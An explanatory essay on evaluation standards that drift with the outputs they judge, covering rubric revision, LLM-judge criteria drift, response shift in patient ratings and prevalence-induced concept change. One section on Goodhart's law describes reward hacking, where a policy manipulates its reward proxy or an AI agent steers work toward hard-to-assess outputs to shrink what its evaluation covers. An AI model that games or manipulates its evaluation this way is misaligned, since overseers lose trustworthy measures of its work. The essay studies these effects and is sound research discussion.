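# Evaluation metrics that shift in response to the outputs they assess

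## What it means for a standard to move with the outputs it judges

An evaluation metric scores work against a standard, and two scores are comparable only if the standard was the same for both. Often the standard changes, and sometimes the work being evaluated causes the change. For example, a teacher is marking fifty essays with a scheme that deducts half a point for a missing citation. Nearly all of the first twenty essays lack the citation, so the teacher decides that the question must have been unclear and drops the deduction for the other thirty. Essays 5 and 50 may now have different marks for writing of the same quality, and nothing in the mark book shows that the standard changed.

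Teachers routinely revise mark schemes like this, and some software makes it easy. *Gradescope* (2017) presents an online system for marking handwritten homework and exams. Its main innovation is a "dynamically evolving rubric" (a list of criteria with points attached) for each question. In an example from the University of Dayton's *simplify with gradescope*, a teacher partway through marking an economics exam remembers that most of the class had the flu on the day a certain topic was taught, and changes the deduction for misidentifying the consumer's utility function from one point to zero. The software then corrects every exam already marked, so the whole class is again under one rubric, which the teacher with the fifty essays failed to achieve. But the class's marks still aren't comparable with those of an earlier class that sat the same exam and lost the point.

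Both teachers changed a standard because of the outputs they were using it to judge. Such a change is an output-driven shift.

### The parts of a standard

An output is anything being judged, such as an answer, a design, a painting or a period of behaviour. The standard is everything that turns the output into a score. It consists of the criteria, the judge, the comparison set and the scale, and outputs can affect each of these in different ways.

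The criteria are the qualities that count and their weights. Evaluators may revise them after seeing an output with a fault or merit that nobody foresaw, or one that shows a criterion makes little sense as written. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift and compared it to instructors updating a rubric to reflect common errors as they grade.

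A judge (the person, panel or program that applies the criteria) can come to interpret the same written criteria differently after a run of strong or weak work. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017), a study of the marking of an English examination in China, describes raters who keep modifying their "inner criteria" while the official rubric stays the same.

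The comparison set is the earlier or rival outputs against which a new one is scored. It matters wherever a score depends on rank or novelty. If a mark scheme gives a point for originality, the first essay to make a clever argument earns the point and the tenth does not, because the comparison set now includes the earlier essays the teacher has read. This happens without anyone changing their mind.

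The scale is the rule that converts a judgement into a number, including its end points and the boundaries between grades. In the examination that Zhao and colleagues studied, the scale ran to 20 points in five classes, with 16 to 20 as the top class. Suppose a rater gives a very good essay 20 on the first morning and reads a better one that afternoon. The rater can't give a higher mark, so they can either give both essays 20 or start giving very good essays 18. If they start giving 18, the afternoon's essay has changed the scale.

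One striking output may well shift several parts of a standard at once. Separating the parts is still useful in practice, because a written rubric fixes only the criteria and perhaps the scale. Even if a school forbids any change to its rubric, the judge or the comparison set can still shift.

### Notation, and a score that rises from 6.0 to 6.5

Write M_t(y) for the score that the standard in force at date t gives to output y. M covers all four parts, so a change in any of them is a change in M. A date can be a year, a marking session or a single essay. When outputs move the standard,

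M_(t+1) = F(M_t, y_1, …, y_t)

where y_1, …, y_t are the outputs judged so far and F is the rule by which they alter the standard. People seldom write F down. For the teacher above it would run roughly: if most essays fail a requirement, drop the requirement.

Now compare an output y, judged at date t, with a later output y′, judged at date t+1. The difference between the two scores splits into two terms:

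M_(t+1)(y′) − M_t(y) = [M_t(y′) − M_t(y)] + [M_(t+1)(y′) − M_t(y′)]

M_t(y′) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the identity holds for any standard and any outputs. The first bracket, called the output term, is the change in outputs under the old standard. The second, called the standard term, is the change in the standard, applied to the new output.

Let y be essay 5 and y′ essay 50. Both lack the citation and are otherwise equally good, so the old mark scheme gives each 6.0. The new scheme drops the half-point deduction and gives essay 50 a mark of 6.5. The output term is 0 and the standard term is 0.5, so the whole rise comes from the change in standard. If essay 50 were weaker, worth 5.7 under the old scheme, it would get 6.2 under the new one. The output term would then be −0.3 and the standard term 0.5, so the mark would rise by 0.2 even though the writing got worse.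 The same arithmetic works for averages over whole batches.

Ordinary marking never produces M_t(y′), the new output's score under the old standard. The mark book contains 6.0 and 6.5, which fit a better essay under a fixed scheme just as well as an equally good essay under a softer one. Testing organisations do extra scoring to get round this. In trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes as common practice, raters on a later occasion rescore a set of responses from an earlier one. This measures the change in the standard on the old outputs, whereas the identity above uses the new ones, so the two figures can differ.

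### Systems that learn from their scores

Much of the recent writing on moving standards concerns computer systems that train on the scores they receive. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its outputs or actions, and training changes this rule. The reward function gives the rewards whose total the system is trained to maximise. It is a metric in the sense used above, but a mistake in it changes what the system learns to do as well as how somebody rates the result.

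Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often collect human judgements of sample outputs, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model in place of a hand-written reward function. Developers can also replace human graders with LLM judges, which are large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language) prompted or trained to score outputs, often against a rubric. Shankar and colleagues explain that developers use LLM judges for qualities that are hard to express in code, such as conciseness, and warn that the judges' prompts are sensitive to seemingly minor changes in wording. The standard therefore includes both the model and the exact wording of its prompt.

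### Gaming, external drift and noise

A score can mislead even when the outputs don't shift the metric. The best-known way is gaming, where people or systems find outputs that score well on a fixed metric without being good. One of two adages from the 1970s that describe this problem comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He had helped to estimate an apparently stable relation between the money the public held, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Banks then began to compete for deposits with higher interest rates, and by 1973 the relation had broken down for the main measure of money. Goodhart's law, as quoted by Steele (1999) in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, is that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody uses it to control events. Steele adds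 that such regularities are real but depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how the remark passed from monetary economics through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a schools programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Neither the test nor its scoring changed, so the whole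 gain falls in the output term of the identity above, and an auditor who checked only whether the standard had moved would have found nothing wrong.

Formal treatments of Goodhart's law mostly keep the metric fixed too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure M as the goal G plus a random discrepancy ξ. Choosing outputs by M does very little harm when ξ is normally distributed. But if the extreme values of ξ follow a power law and are more common than those of G, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores, and an output at the very top is probably there because of a huge error.

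*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the correlation existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The 2022 paper describes its own models as too weak to do this, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems would.

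When an agent games a metric by manipulating the evaluation itself, the result is close to a standard that shifts with the outputs it judges. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) tries to distinguish this from gaming a fixed evaluation. In its "Goodhart regime", an AI agent faces a fixed evaluation that covers only some dimensions of quality, and moves its effort towards those. In its "Campbell regime", the agent also puts effort into outputs that are harder to assess accurately, which effectively reduces what the evaluation covers. The paper conjectures that an agent moves from the first regime to the second at some threshold of capability, beyond which a more capable agent may leave its principal worse off. It offers a partial argument for the threshold and acknowledges that it has no proof.

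The notation suggests a different place for the border, which can be tested by scoring an old output again. If essay 5 would still get 6.0, the standard has not moved, however badly the judge handled essay 50. A reader who loses track of the argument in a forty-page essay and marks it generously has a blind spot, which the writer may have exploited. But that reader may still mark short essays exactly as before. By this test, much of the "Campbell regime" is gaming. It becomes an output-driven shift when hard cases change how the judge scores other outputs, for instance if the reader gives up checking arguments in long essays and then stops checking them in short ones too.

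External drift is a change in the standard from causes unrelated to the outputs, such as a new head of department ordering stricter marking or a company replacing the language model behind an LLM judge. The old essay would get a different mark in these cases too, so rescoring detects the movement without revealing its cause. The drift is external if the standard would have moved in the same way had the outputs been different. Zhao and colleagues attribute the changes in their raters' inner criteria to fatigue or practice. Fatigue is an external cause, since raters marking for five successive days would be tired by the fifth whatever the essays contained, but what they learn through practice depends on the essays. An external change can also lead to one caused by the outputs. Shankar and colleagues warn that if a developer replaces the model that writes the answers, for reasons unrelated to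 earlier answers, the graders see new kinds of answer and may revise their criteria because of them.

Scores can also vary because of random inconsistency, or noise. A grader who reads the same essay twice may give it 6.0 and then 6.5 without any change of standard. In the examination that Zhao and colleagues studied, two raters scored each essay independently, and a third scored it if they differed by four points or more. Averaging independent scores partly cancels random errors, but it does not remove a shift that the raters share, and two raters who have both grown lenient will still agree closely. Scoring many essays helps to separate noise from a shift, because noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. If a second reading differs from the first by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, a rise of 0.5 on one essay could easily be chance. Over a hundred essays,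 the average change has a standard error of 0.1, so an average rise of 0.5 is hard to put down to chance.

### Why a shift is not always an error

The teacher with the fifty essays may have been right to revise the marking scheme. If the question was unclear, the missing citations were weak evidence of the students' ability, and the new scheme measures their work better than the old one. In that case, the mistake was leaving the first twenty marks unchanged. But a teacher who had simply become used to missing citations would have made the same revision and produced the same 6.5. The two-term identity cannot distinguish these cases because it includes the old and new standards but not the quality both are supposed to measure.

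Research on evaluating language models differs on how to regard criteria that change in response to outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring with LLMs, treats it as normal for users to discover criteria as they read outputs, and criticizes other tools for requiring criteria upfront. Participants in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also adapted and expanded their criteria in response to what they read, but the paper raises the possibility that this was overfitting, meaning that the criteria had come to fit the peculiarities of those outputs. It finds this less concerning in lay users, whose role may be to shape criteria around their own needs as they read.

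New outputs can help test whether a revised standard is sound. The teacher's revised scheme should also make sense of essays from another class if it rests on a real insight about the question, but probably won't if it rests on a quirk of the first twenty. It also helps to state the purpose of the evaluation beforehand. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation practices for LLM judges, has users record the concept they want to measure separately from the criteria used to measure it. Someone can then check a revised criterion against the concept instead of against the outputs that prompted the revision. This check depends on the quality of the record, and people who learn what they want by reading outputs may have had little to write down beforehand.

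## Grading criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues came across criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks on an LLM's outputs and see whether those checks agree with their own judgement. A developer gives EvalGen a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria in ordinary language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is either a short Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge, and returns true or false. While the candidates run, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades. A report card then shows what share of the bad outputs the chosen checks catch and what share of the good ones they wrongly fail.

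This works only if the grades reflect a standard that the developer already holds. Nine practitioners who had built LLM products tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They wrote checks for a prompt that had GPT-3.5-Turbo pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Five of the nine graded hesitantly, with an "I guess" or a questioning "sure". Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading outputs and working out what was wrong with the bad ones. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. EvalGen lets users grade a few outputs before they choose any criteria, and two participants did so. But participants who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more, and even went back to change earlier grades.

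### New criteria and new readings of old ones

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A list of "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "shoes" would fail the first version and pass the second.

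Graders can also interpret a criterion differently even when its wording stays the same. Everyone in the study had a criterion against hashtags in the list of entities. After grading several outputs, one participant came to believe this meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not yield Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's grades.

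One of the two participants with the proper-noun criterion twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Such grades make the participant's opinion look steadier than it was. They may also lead EvalGen to choose a check that enforces a standard the participant has given up.

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but it had only nine participants and one main task, so it can't establish how common drift is. The participants responded to a recruitment post on Twitter, had little time to revise their checks repeatedly, and never used them on a running product. They read outputs from a 2023-era model, and a stronger one might have surprised them less. Nobody spent the same 40 minutes thinking about the criteria without seeing outputs, so some of the refinement may have come from extra thought alone.

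### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* records what people wanted from LLM outputs before they saw any. The participants were ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay users who had once sought help from a dietitian or a tutor. For each of three scenarios, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three LLM outputs, and refined or added to their criteria. Five LLMs went through the same two stages.

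Before seeing outputs, the experts mostly wrote down professional knowledge. One dietitian required cereal recommendations to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. After seeing outputs, the experts wrote more about presentation. The dietitians, who had written no criteria about whether the answer was understandable, now wrote an average of 4.2 each. Neither group of experts had mentioned visual formatting at first, though lay users had. The dietitians then averaged 1.4 criteria on formatting and the teachers 1.8. The second-stage figures count only new and refined criteria, so a low number for a topic doesn't mean people stopped caring about it.

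People also wrote criteria in response to errors. One output recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so the dietitian added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. The LLMs did not flag the problem, and their second-stage criteria tended to describe what the outputs already contained.

The people also did this, to a lesser degree. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give such a verdict right away. Because criteria from all three groups converged on features like this, the study raised the possibility of overfitting. It offers belief updating as one explanation, since people who see the same evidence tend to revise their views in the same direction. If that is the cause, agreement between graders who have read the same outputs is weak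 support for a new criterion. The study did not test whether the earlier or the later criteria produced more reliable scores.

### Whether criteria settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants' criteria would have settled after another hour or two of grading, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could always prompt new changes. They compare grading to the law, where judges keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. By contrast, many methods for calibrating LLM judges rely on large sets of expert labels made with criteria settled in advance.

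Criteria that depend on outputs could still settle. One model's outputs on one task follow a limited range of patterns, and a grader will probably have seen most of these patterns after a few hundred outputs. The criteria would then be stable for that model, but might change again when a developer replaced it. Forty minutes of grading is too short to show whether criteria settle or keep changing indefinitely, and the larger and longer studies published since have each tested only part of the question.

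The closest quantitative test is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), in which 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They scored each idea overall and on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Zhang, Wang and Chen inferred from the ratings how much weight each quality carried in the overall score, and found no significant change in the weights between rounds. This counts against the idea that people's priorities constantly change. However, the raters could not add to the criteria they were given, so the study could not have detected the first form of drift.

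The study by Zhang and colleagues has some bearing on the second form because each person rated one idea in both rounds. Agreement between the two ratings, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. People may have read "clarity" differently the second time or simply rated it inconsistently, and one repeated idea per person isn't enough to tell which.

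Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, found more change. Their 25 annotators marked up dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager, choosing from 20 influence techniques and describing the likely consequences in their own words. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch, using the same definitions throughout. On the second pass, the psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences, up from 2.28, while the average for non-experts (teenagers, parents and teachers) rose only from 2.45 to 2.51. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence, which is reasonable because the later answers were generally more detailed as well as more numerous, but they had no correct labels to check it against. They also held a session to answer annotators'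 questions after the first 30 texts, which may have caused some of the change.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in natural language processing papers, provides some evidence that grading criteria can settle early. After the first fifth of the work, one of its two annotators called a steady proportion of passages annoying. The other's proportion was steady within each of two batches, labelled on different days, but jumped between them. When passages came up a second time without warning, one annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. A steady proportion is only indirect evidence of steady criteria, because a grader could call the same share of passages annoying for different reasons.

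Projects that need stable definitions often stop changing them. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) describes seven raters who labelled nearly 12,000 online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. The raters helped refine the definitions over three training sessions, after which the wording was final. For the rest of the ten-week project, a researcher still met them every week to discuss difficult examples and align their interpretations.

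### Discovery and accommodation

Even if criteria stop changing, the final versions may be wrong. A grader who reads outputs may discover a requirement they already held but had never put into words. They may also accommodate the system by changing a requirement to fit what it produces. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling seems to have discovered a requirement, since the objection came from professional knowledge and went against the output. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks more like accommodation, because it excused a fault that the model kept committing. It could still be defended, since the participants may have written "all" without considering partly successful answers, then realised that a list with one stray common noun was still useful.

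The two participants' grades for a better model would show why they changed their criterion from "all" to "most". If they would have kept "all" for a model that nearly always returned proper nouns, their criterion followed the model's ability. If they would have changed to "most" at the first harmless exception, they had learned something about what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues did not run this comparison.

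Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, made the problem easier to measure by using LLMs in place of the human grader. Their system collects attempts at a spreadsheet task, looks for differences between them that the rubric misses, and revises the rubric. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt enters formulas that update when the data changes, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. A rubric that only checks the numbers scores both equally, and its author might not have thought of the difference without seeing both attempts.

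The researchers then revised rubrics using attempts from three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They audited 19 revisions to rubrics that the system had accepted when it was given only one attempt, and counted 11 improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral changes. In 11 of the 19 tasks the benchmark's own reference answer was wrong, so a model's disagreement with a rubric was often justified. The regressions included revisions that allowed a mistake all three models had made. Comparing attempts can't expose a fault they all share, and their agreement can make the correct criterion look unfair.

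Most of these revisions were discoveries, but about a fifth made the rubric worse. AI agents carried out the audit, and the system had validated the revised rubrics on the same outputs that the study graded, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The revisions also depended heavily on which outputs the system saw. It changed 30 of 259 rubrics when working from a single model's attempts and 29 when working from the three models' attempts, but only 9 rubrics were in both groups.

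### What it costs to keep the grades comparable

One of EvalGen's users thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Grading a sample first takes little effort and reveals surprises before many grades depend on the old criteria. However, the grader then sees how the system tends to respond before committing to any criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* therefore recommends that experts write criteria from the prompt alone and review outputs afterward if the budget allows. Going by the times in that study, adding the review takes an expert perhaps ten extra minutes per scenario, and writing the criteria first leaves a dated list that shows every later change.

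Scoring each criterion separately makes a revision easier to trace. In EvalGen, a thumbs-up means that an output meets every criterion, and three participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once. Separate scores would solve this, but grading 100 outputs on seven criteria would then take 700 judgements instead of 100.

Recording a judgement on each criterion saves effort when a criterion changes and the grader has to regrade earlier outputs. Suppose a grader with 100 outputs revises a criterion after the 20th, the 50th and the 80th. Regrading everything each time adds 20 + 50 + 80 = 150 gradings to the original 100. Relaxing the proper-noun criterion from "all" to "most" can only help outputs that failed it, so the grader needs to regrade only those. If the grader had recorded only a thumbs up or down, they would have to reread every rejected output, because the record wouldn't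 show which criterion it failed. A new criterion can only hurt outputs that had passed, so the grader must reread all of those.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a system for this kind of selective regrading in large collections of labelled data. After someone revises a definition, the system finds the items the revision could affect. It automatically relabels those to which a computer can apply the new definition exactly, and sends people a selection of the ambiguous ones.

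Regrading with an LLM judge is cheaper still, but the judge's verdicts may not reflect the revised criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 medical conversations, kept each answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. Another LLM wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so a few may have been faulty, though hardly enough to explain figures this low. A developer who regrades with such a judge and sees the same scores could wrongly conclude that the revision made no difference.

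A changed grade can also be misleading. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics with LLMs, has a reviewing model compare an answer's grades under the old and new criteria. The reviewer must check that a new failing grade follows from a justified change and reject revisions that would exclude valid answers. This adds another round of review to every revision, and someone may need to check the reviewer's judgement because it is also an LLM.

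The remaining safeguard is to test the revised criteria on outputs that nobody used to write them. A grader who sets aside 20 of the 100 outputs has only 80 left to learn from, and if those 20 lead to another revision, the grader needs a fresh unseen set. Failures are likely at this stage because criteria drawn from a handful of outputs must become rules that cover every input, and *Who's Keeping Score?* notes that these rules become more complex as the data becomes more diverse. The unseen outputs should also come from more than one system. A criterion changed to allow one model's habit will pass a test on a hundred new outputs from that model, because those outputs will have the same habit.

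## Judges whose standards change with what they have seen

A judge can become more lenient or stricter without changing any written criteria, and often without noticing. Researchers who ask patients to rate their own quality of life call this response shift, and they have to deal with it constantly because patients are judging their own condition as it changes.

### Response shift and the then-test

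Suppose a patient rates her mobility at 40 out of 100 before treatment and 60 afterwards. The 20-point difference measures her improvement only if she used the same standard both times. This concern dates from educational measurement in the 1970s. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* recounts the argument of G. S. Howard and colleagues that people rate themselves against an internalised standard, which a course or treatment may change between the two ratings. The difference then combines the change in the person with the change in the standard.

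Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who study quality of life, distinguish three kinds of response shift. Recalibration is a change in how someone reads the scale. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that the ends of a scale may come to seem more or less extreme. After a kidney stone, someone may picture a much worse "worst pain imaginable" and so give an old backache a lower number. Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts, as when a patient who can no longer run starts to care less about fitness and more about friends. In reconceptualisation, a person redefines the thing they are rating. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of psychiatric patients who had never considered bodily symptoms when they thought about depression.

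Recalibration changes the patient's scale, while reprioritization and reconceptualization change the criteria, even though the questionnaire stays the same. The shift is output-driven when illness or recovery causes it, because the questionnaire measures the patient's condition. If a class about depression changes the patient's understanding of the word, the cause is external.

Researchers often look for recalibration with a "then-test". After treatment, patients rate their present state and then immediately rate their earlier state again, using their present standard. Say the patient above now puts her earlier mobility at 30. If y is her old state and y′ her new one, the three ratings are M_t(y) = 40, M_(t+1)(y′) = 60 and M_(t+1)(y) = 30. The change in standard has lowered the old state's score by 10 points. Her improvement is therefore 60 − 30 = 30 points by her present standard, instead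 of the 60 − 40 = 20 points given by the ratings made before and after treatment.

The method reasonably assumes that patients use one standard for two ratings made close together, but it also assumes that they remember their earlier state accurately. Unlike a marker, who can reread an old essay, a patient has to rate last year's knee from memory. If she believes that the operation worked, she may remember the knee as worse than it was, and the then-test will count her faulty memory as recalibration. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* makes this objection in its title.

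*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2026) is a then-test study of patients who had a knee ligament reconstructed. It acknowledges that no valid method separates recalibration from recall error, and it counts only shifts of at least 10 points, a tenth of the scale, as meaningful. This threshold excludes many small memory errors, but if most patients remember their knees as 15 points worse than they were, the whole error is still counted as recalibration.

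Some statistical methods don't rely on patients' memory. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes models that predict a patient's overall rating from ratings of separate areas of life. If the influence of one area on the overall rating changes over time, the patient's priorities may have changed. Another method needs ratings from at least three occasions and identifies patients whose scores move steadily away from the model's predictions. Both methods depend on the model including everything else that could have changed the scores. Researchers can also interview patients, but in one of the studies that *Response shifting* (2026) reviews, many patients said very little or described the same problem in different words at different times, which could look like a change of concept.

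### Concepts that widen as their examples become rare

Memory matters less if the researcher can show people comparable items at the beginning and end of a session. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues did this in seven experiments with Harvard students, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For a random half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6% by trial 351 and stayed there.

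Students who saw a stable mix of blue and purple dots judged the last 200 much as they had judged the first 200. Students who saw blue dots become rare started to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This change mostly affected dots in the middle of the color range, and few students changed their judgments of dots at the extremes.

Levari and colleagues then tried to get rid of the effect. It remained when they told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue. In the third experiment, with 91 students, one group whose blue dots became rare was told to respond the same way if they saw a dot again. Another group was given the same instruction and told that the five most consistent participants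 would win $10 each. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift. With the prize, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than in students given neither the instruction nor the prize offer, so effort may help a little. The prize was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a larger incentive might have done more.

Two more experiments used judgements closer to real evaluation. In one, 48 students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Levari and colleagues had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that caused itching, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals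 fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a stable mix did not.

The students were randomly assigned to see one mix or the other, and both groups completed the same number of trials, so fatigue or practice alone can't explain the difference. What the students had seen changed how they judged. An ethics board could therefore keep rejecting some proposals even as applicants learn to write better ones, and conclude that research standards had hardly improved.

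Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss range–frequency theory, a leading explanation in which people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. A slightly purple dot might sit at 45 on a scale from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue). In an even mix, it is bluer than 45% of the dots. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, it is bluer than about 85% of them, although the extremes haven't changed. If a person gives range and rank equal weight, the dot's apparent position moves from 45 to about 65, and a purple dot now looks blue. They cite later work by Levari that extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, which reduced or removed the effect.

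### Replications, and what feedback does

The effect surprised researchers who study visual search, because they usually find the opposite. People who screen simulated baggage X-rays miss more weapons when weapons are rare, as if their idea of a weapon had narrowed. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the results differed because of whether people were told if their answers were right. They repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did 600 trials with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in both cases the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after trial 200. Once blue was rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in 2018, but fewer with it.

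Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, a person notices that they keep answering "not blue" and may compensate by answering "blue" more often. With feedback, they notice their mistakes. When blue is rare, most mistakes are purple dots called blue, so they become more cautious about answering "blue". The standard moved in both conditions, but most markers resemble the people without feedback, because they assign hundreds of marks and seldom learn which were wrong.

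In a second experiment, 48 people classified rounded and bumpy shapes, and the result with feedback was the same. Without feedback, the concept widened only for people who did the no-feedback half of the task first. People who did the feedback half first kept the cautious standard they had learned there. Training can thus carry over into later judgements made without feedback, along with any bias it produced.

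Lyu and colleagues registered both experiments in advance, so the basic effect on simple visual judgements has good support, but it may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor point to earlier studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which a purely automatic response to frequency would not explain. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the main result of a 2022 study of body size, though it thought the cause probably lay in the experiment. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2026 conference abstract, cite evidence that older adults are not susceptible. On its *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, FORRT nominates the 2018 paper itself for replication and seeks collaborators. Of the seven experiments, the one with research proposals is the closest to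 expert evaluation, but its participants were 84 students acting as an ethics board, which is a narrow basis for claims about experienced reviewers.

Software can respond differently from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On a test where that category was rare, the network recognised every item from the common category but only 61% of those from the rare one, so its concept of the rare category had narrowed. The network had learned from correct labels, which made it more like Lyu and colleagues' participants who got feedback than those who didn't. It was also tiny, so its results are weak evidence of how an LLM judge would behave.

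### One research idea rated twice

These experiments used simple items and changed standards within an hour or so. Zhang, Wang and Chen's study of research ideas, cited in the previous section for its evidence on criteria, tested experts over weeks. In each of two rounds, each of the 63 researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent published paper close to their field. The second round had a new selection of AI ideas but repeated the human-written idea, called the control. The control served as an anchor, an unchanged item that people score again to show whether their standard has moved. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated. Each participant gave each idea nine scores, for a total of 63 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 7,938 ratings.

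The control scored an average of 0.44 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with no change. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis under eight different treatments of outliers, the average rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 but was statistically significant in only one.

In the vocabulary of response shift, the study found only weak evidence of recalibration and no reprioritisation, since the weights on the eight qualities held steady. The evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent is much stronger. The reliability of the control's overall score was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. A single person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

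Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system tuned to people's ratings would still please them later. An LLM wrote 100 ideas for each participant. In the first round, an LLM judge picked six of them using weights the researchers had chosen by hand. Originality and departure from established thinking together received half the total weight, but departure from established thinking turned out to be almost unrelated to participants' overall scores. The researchers then adjusted the judge to match first-round ratings and had it pick six ideas from the same 100 for the second round.

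The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but if participants had become more generous, the same six ideas might have scored higher too. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's change on the control from that person's change on the AI ideas. The average gain became −0.156 (95% interval −0.766 to 0.454), and they concluded that tuning the system had produced only transient gains.

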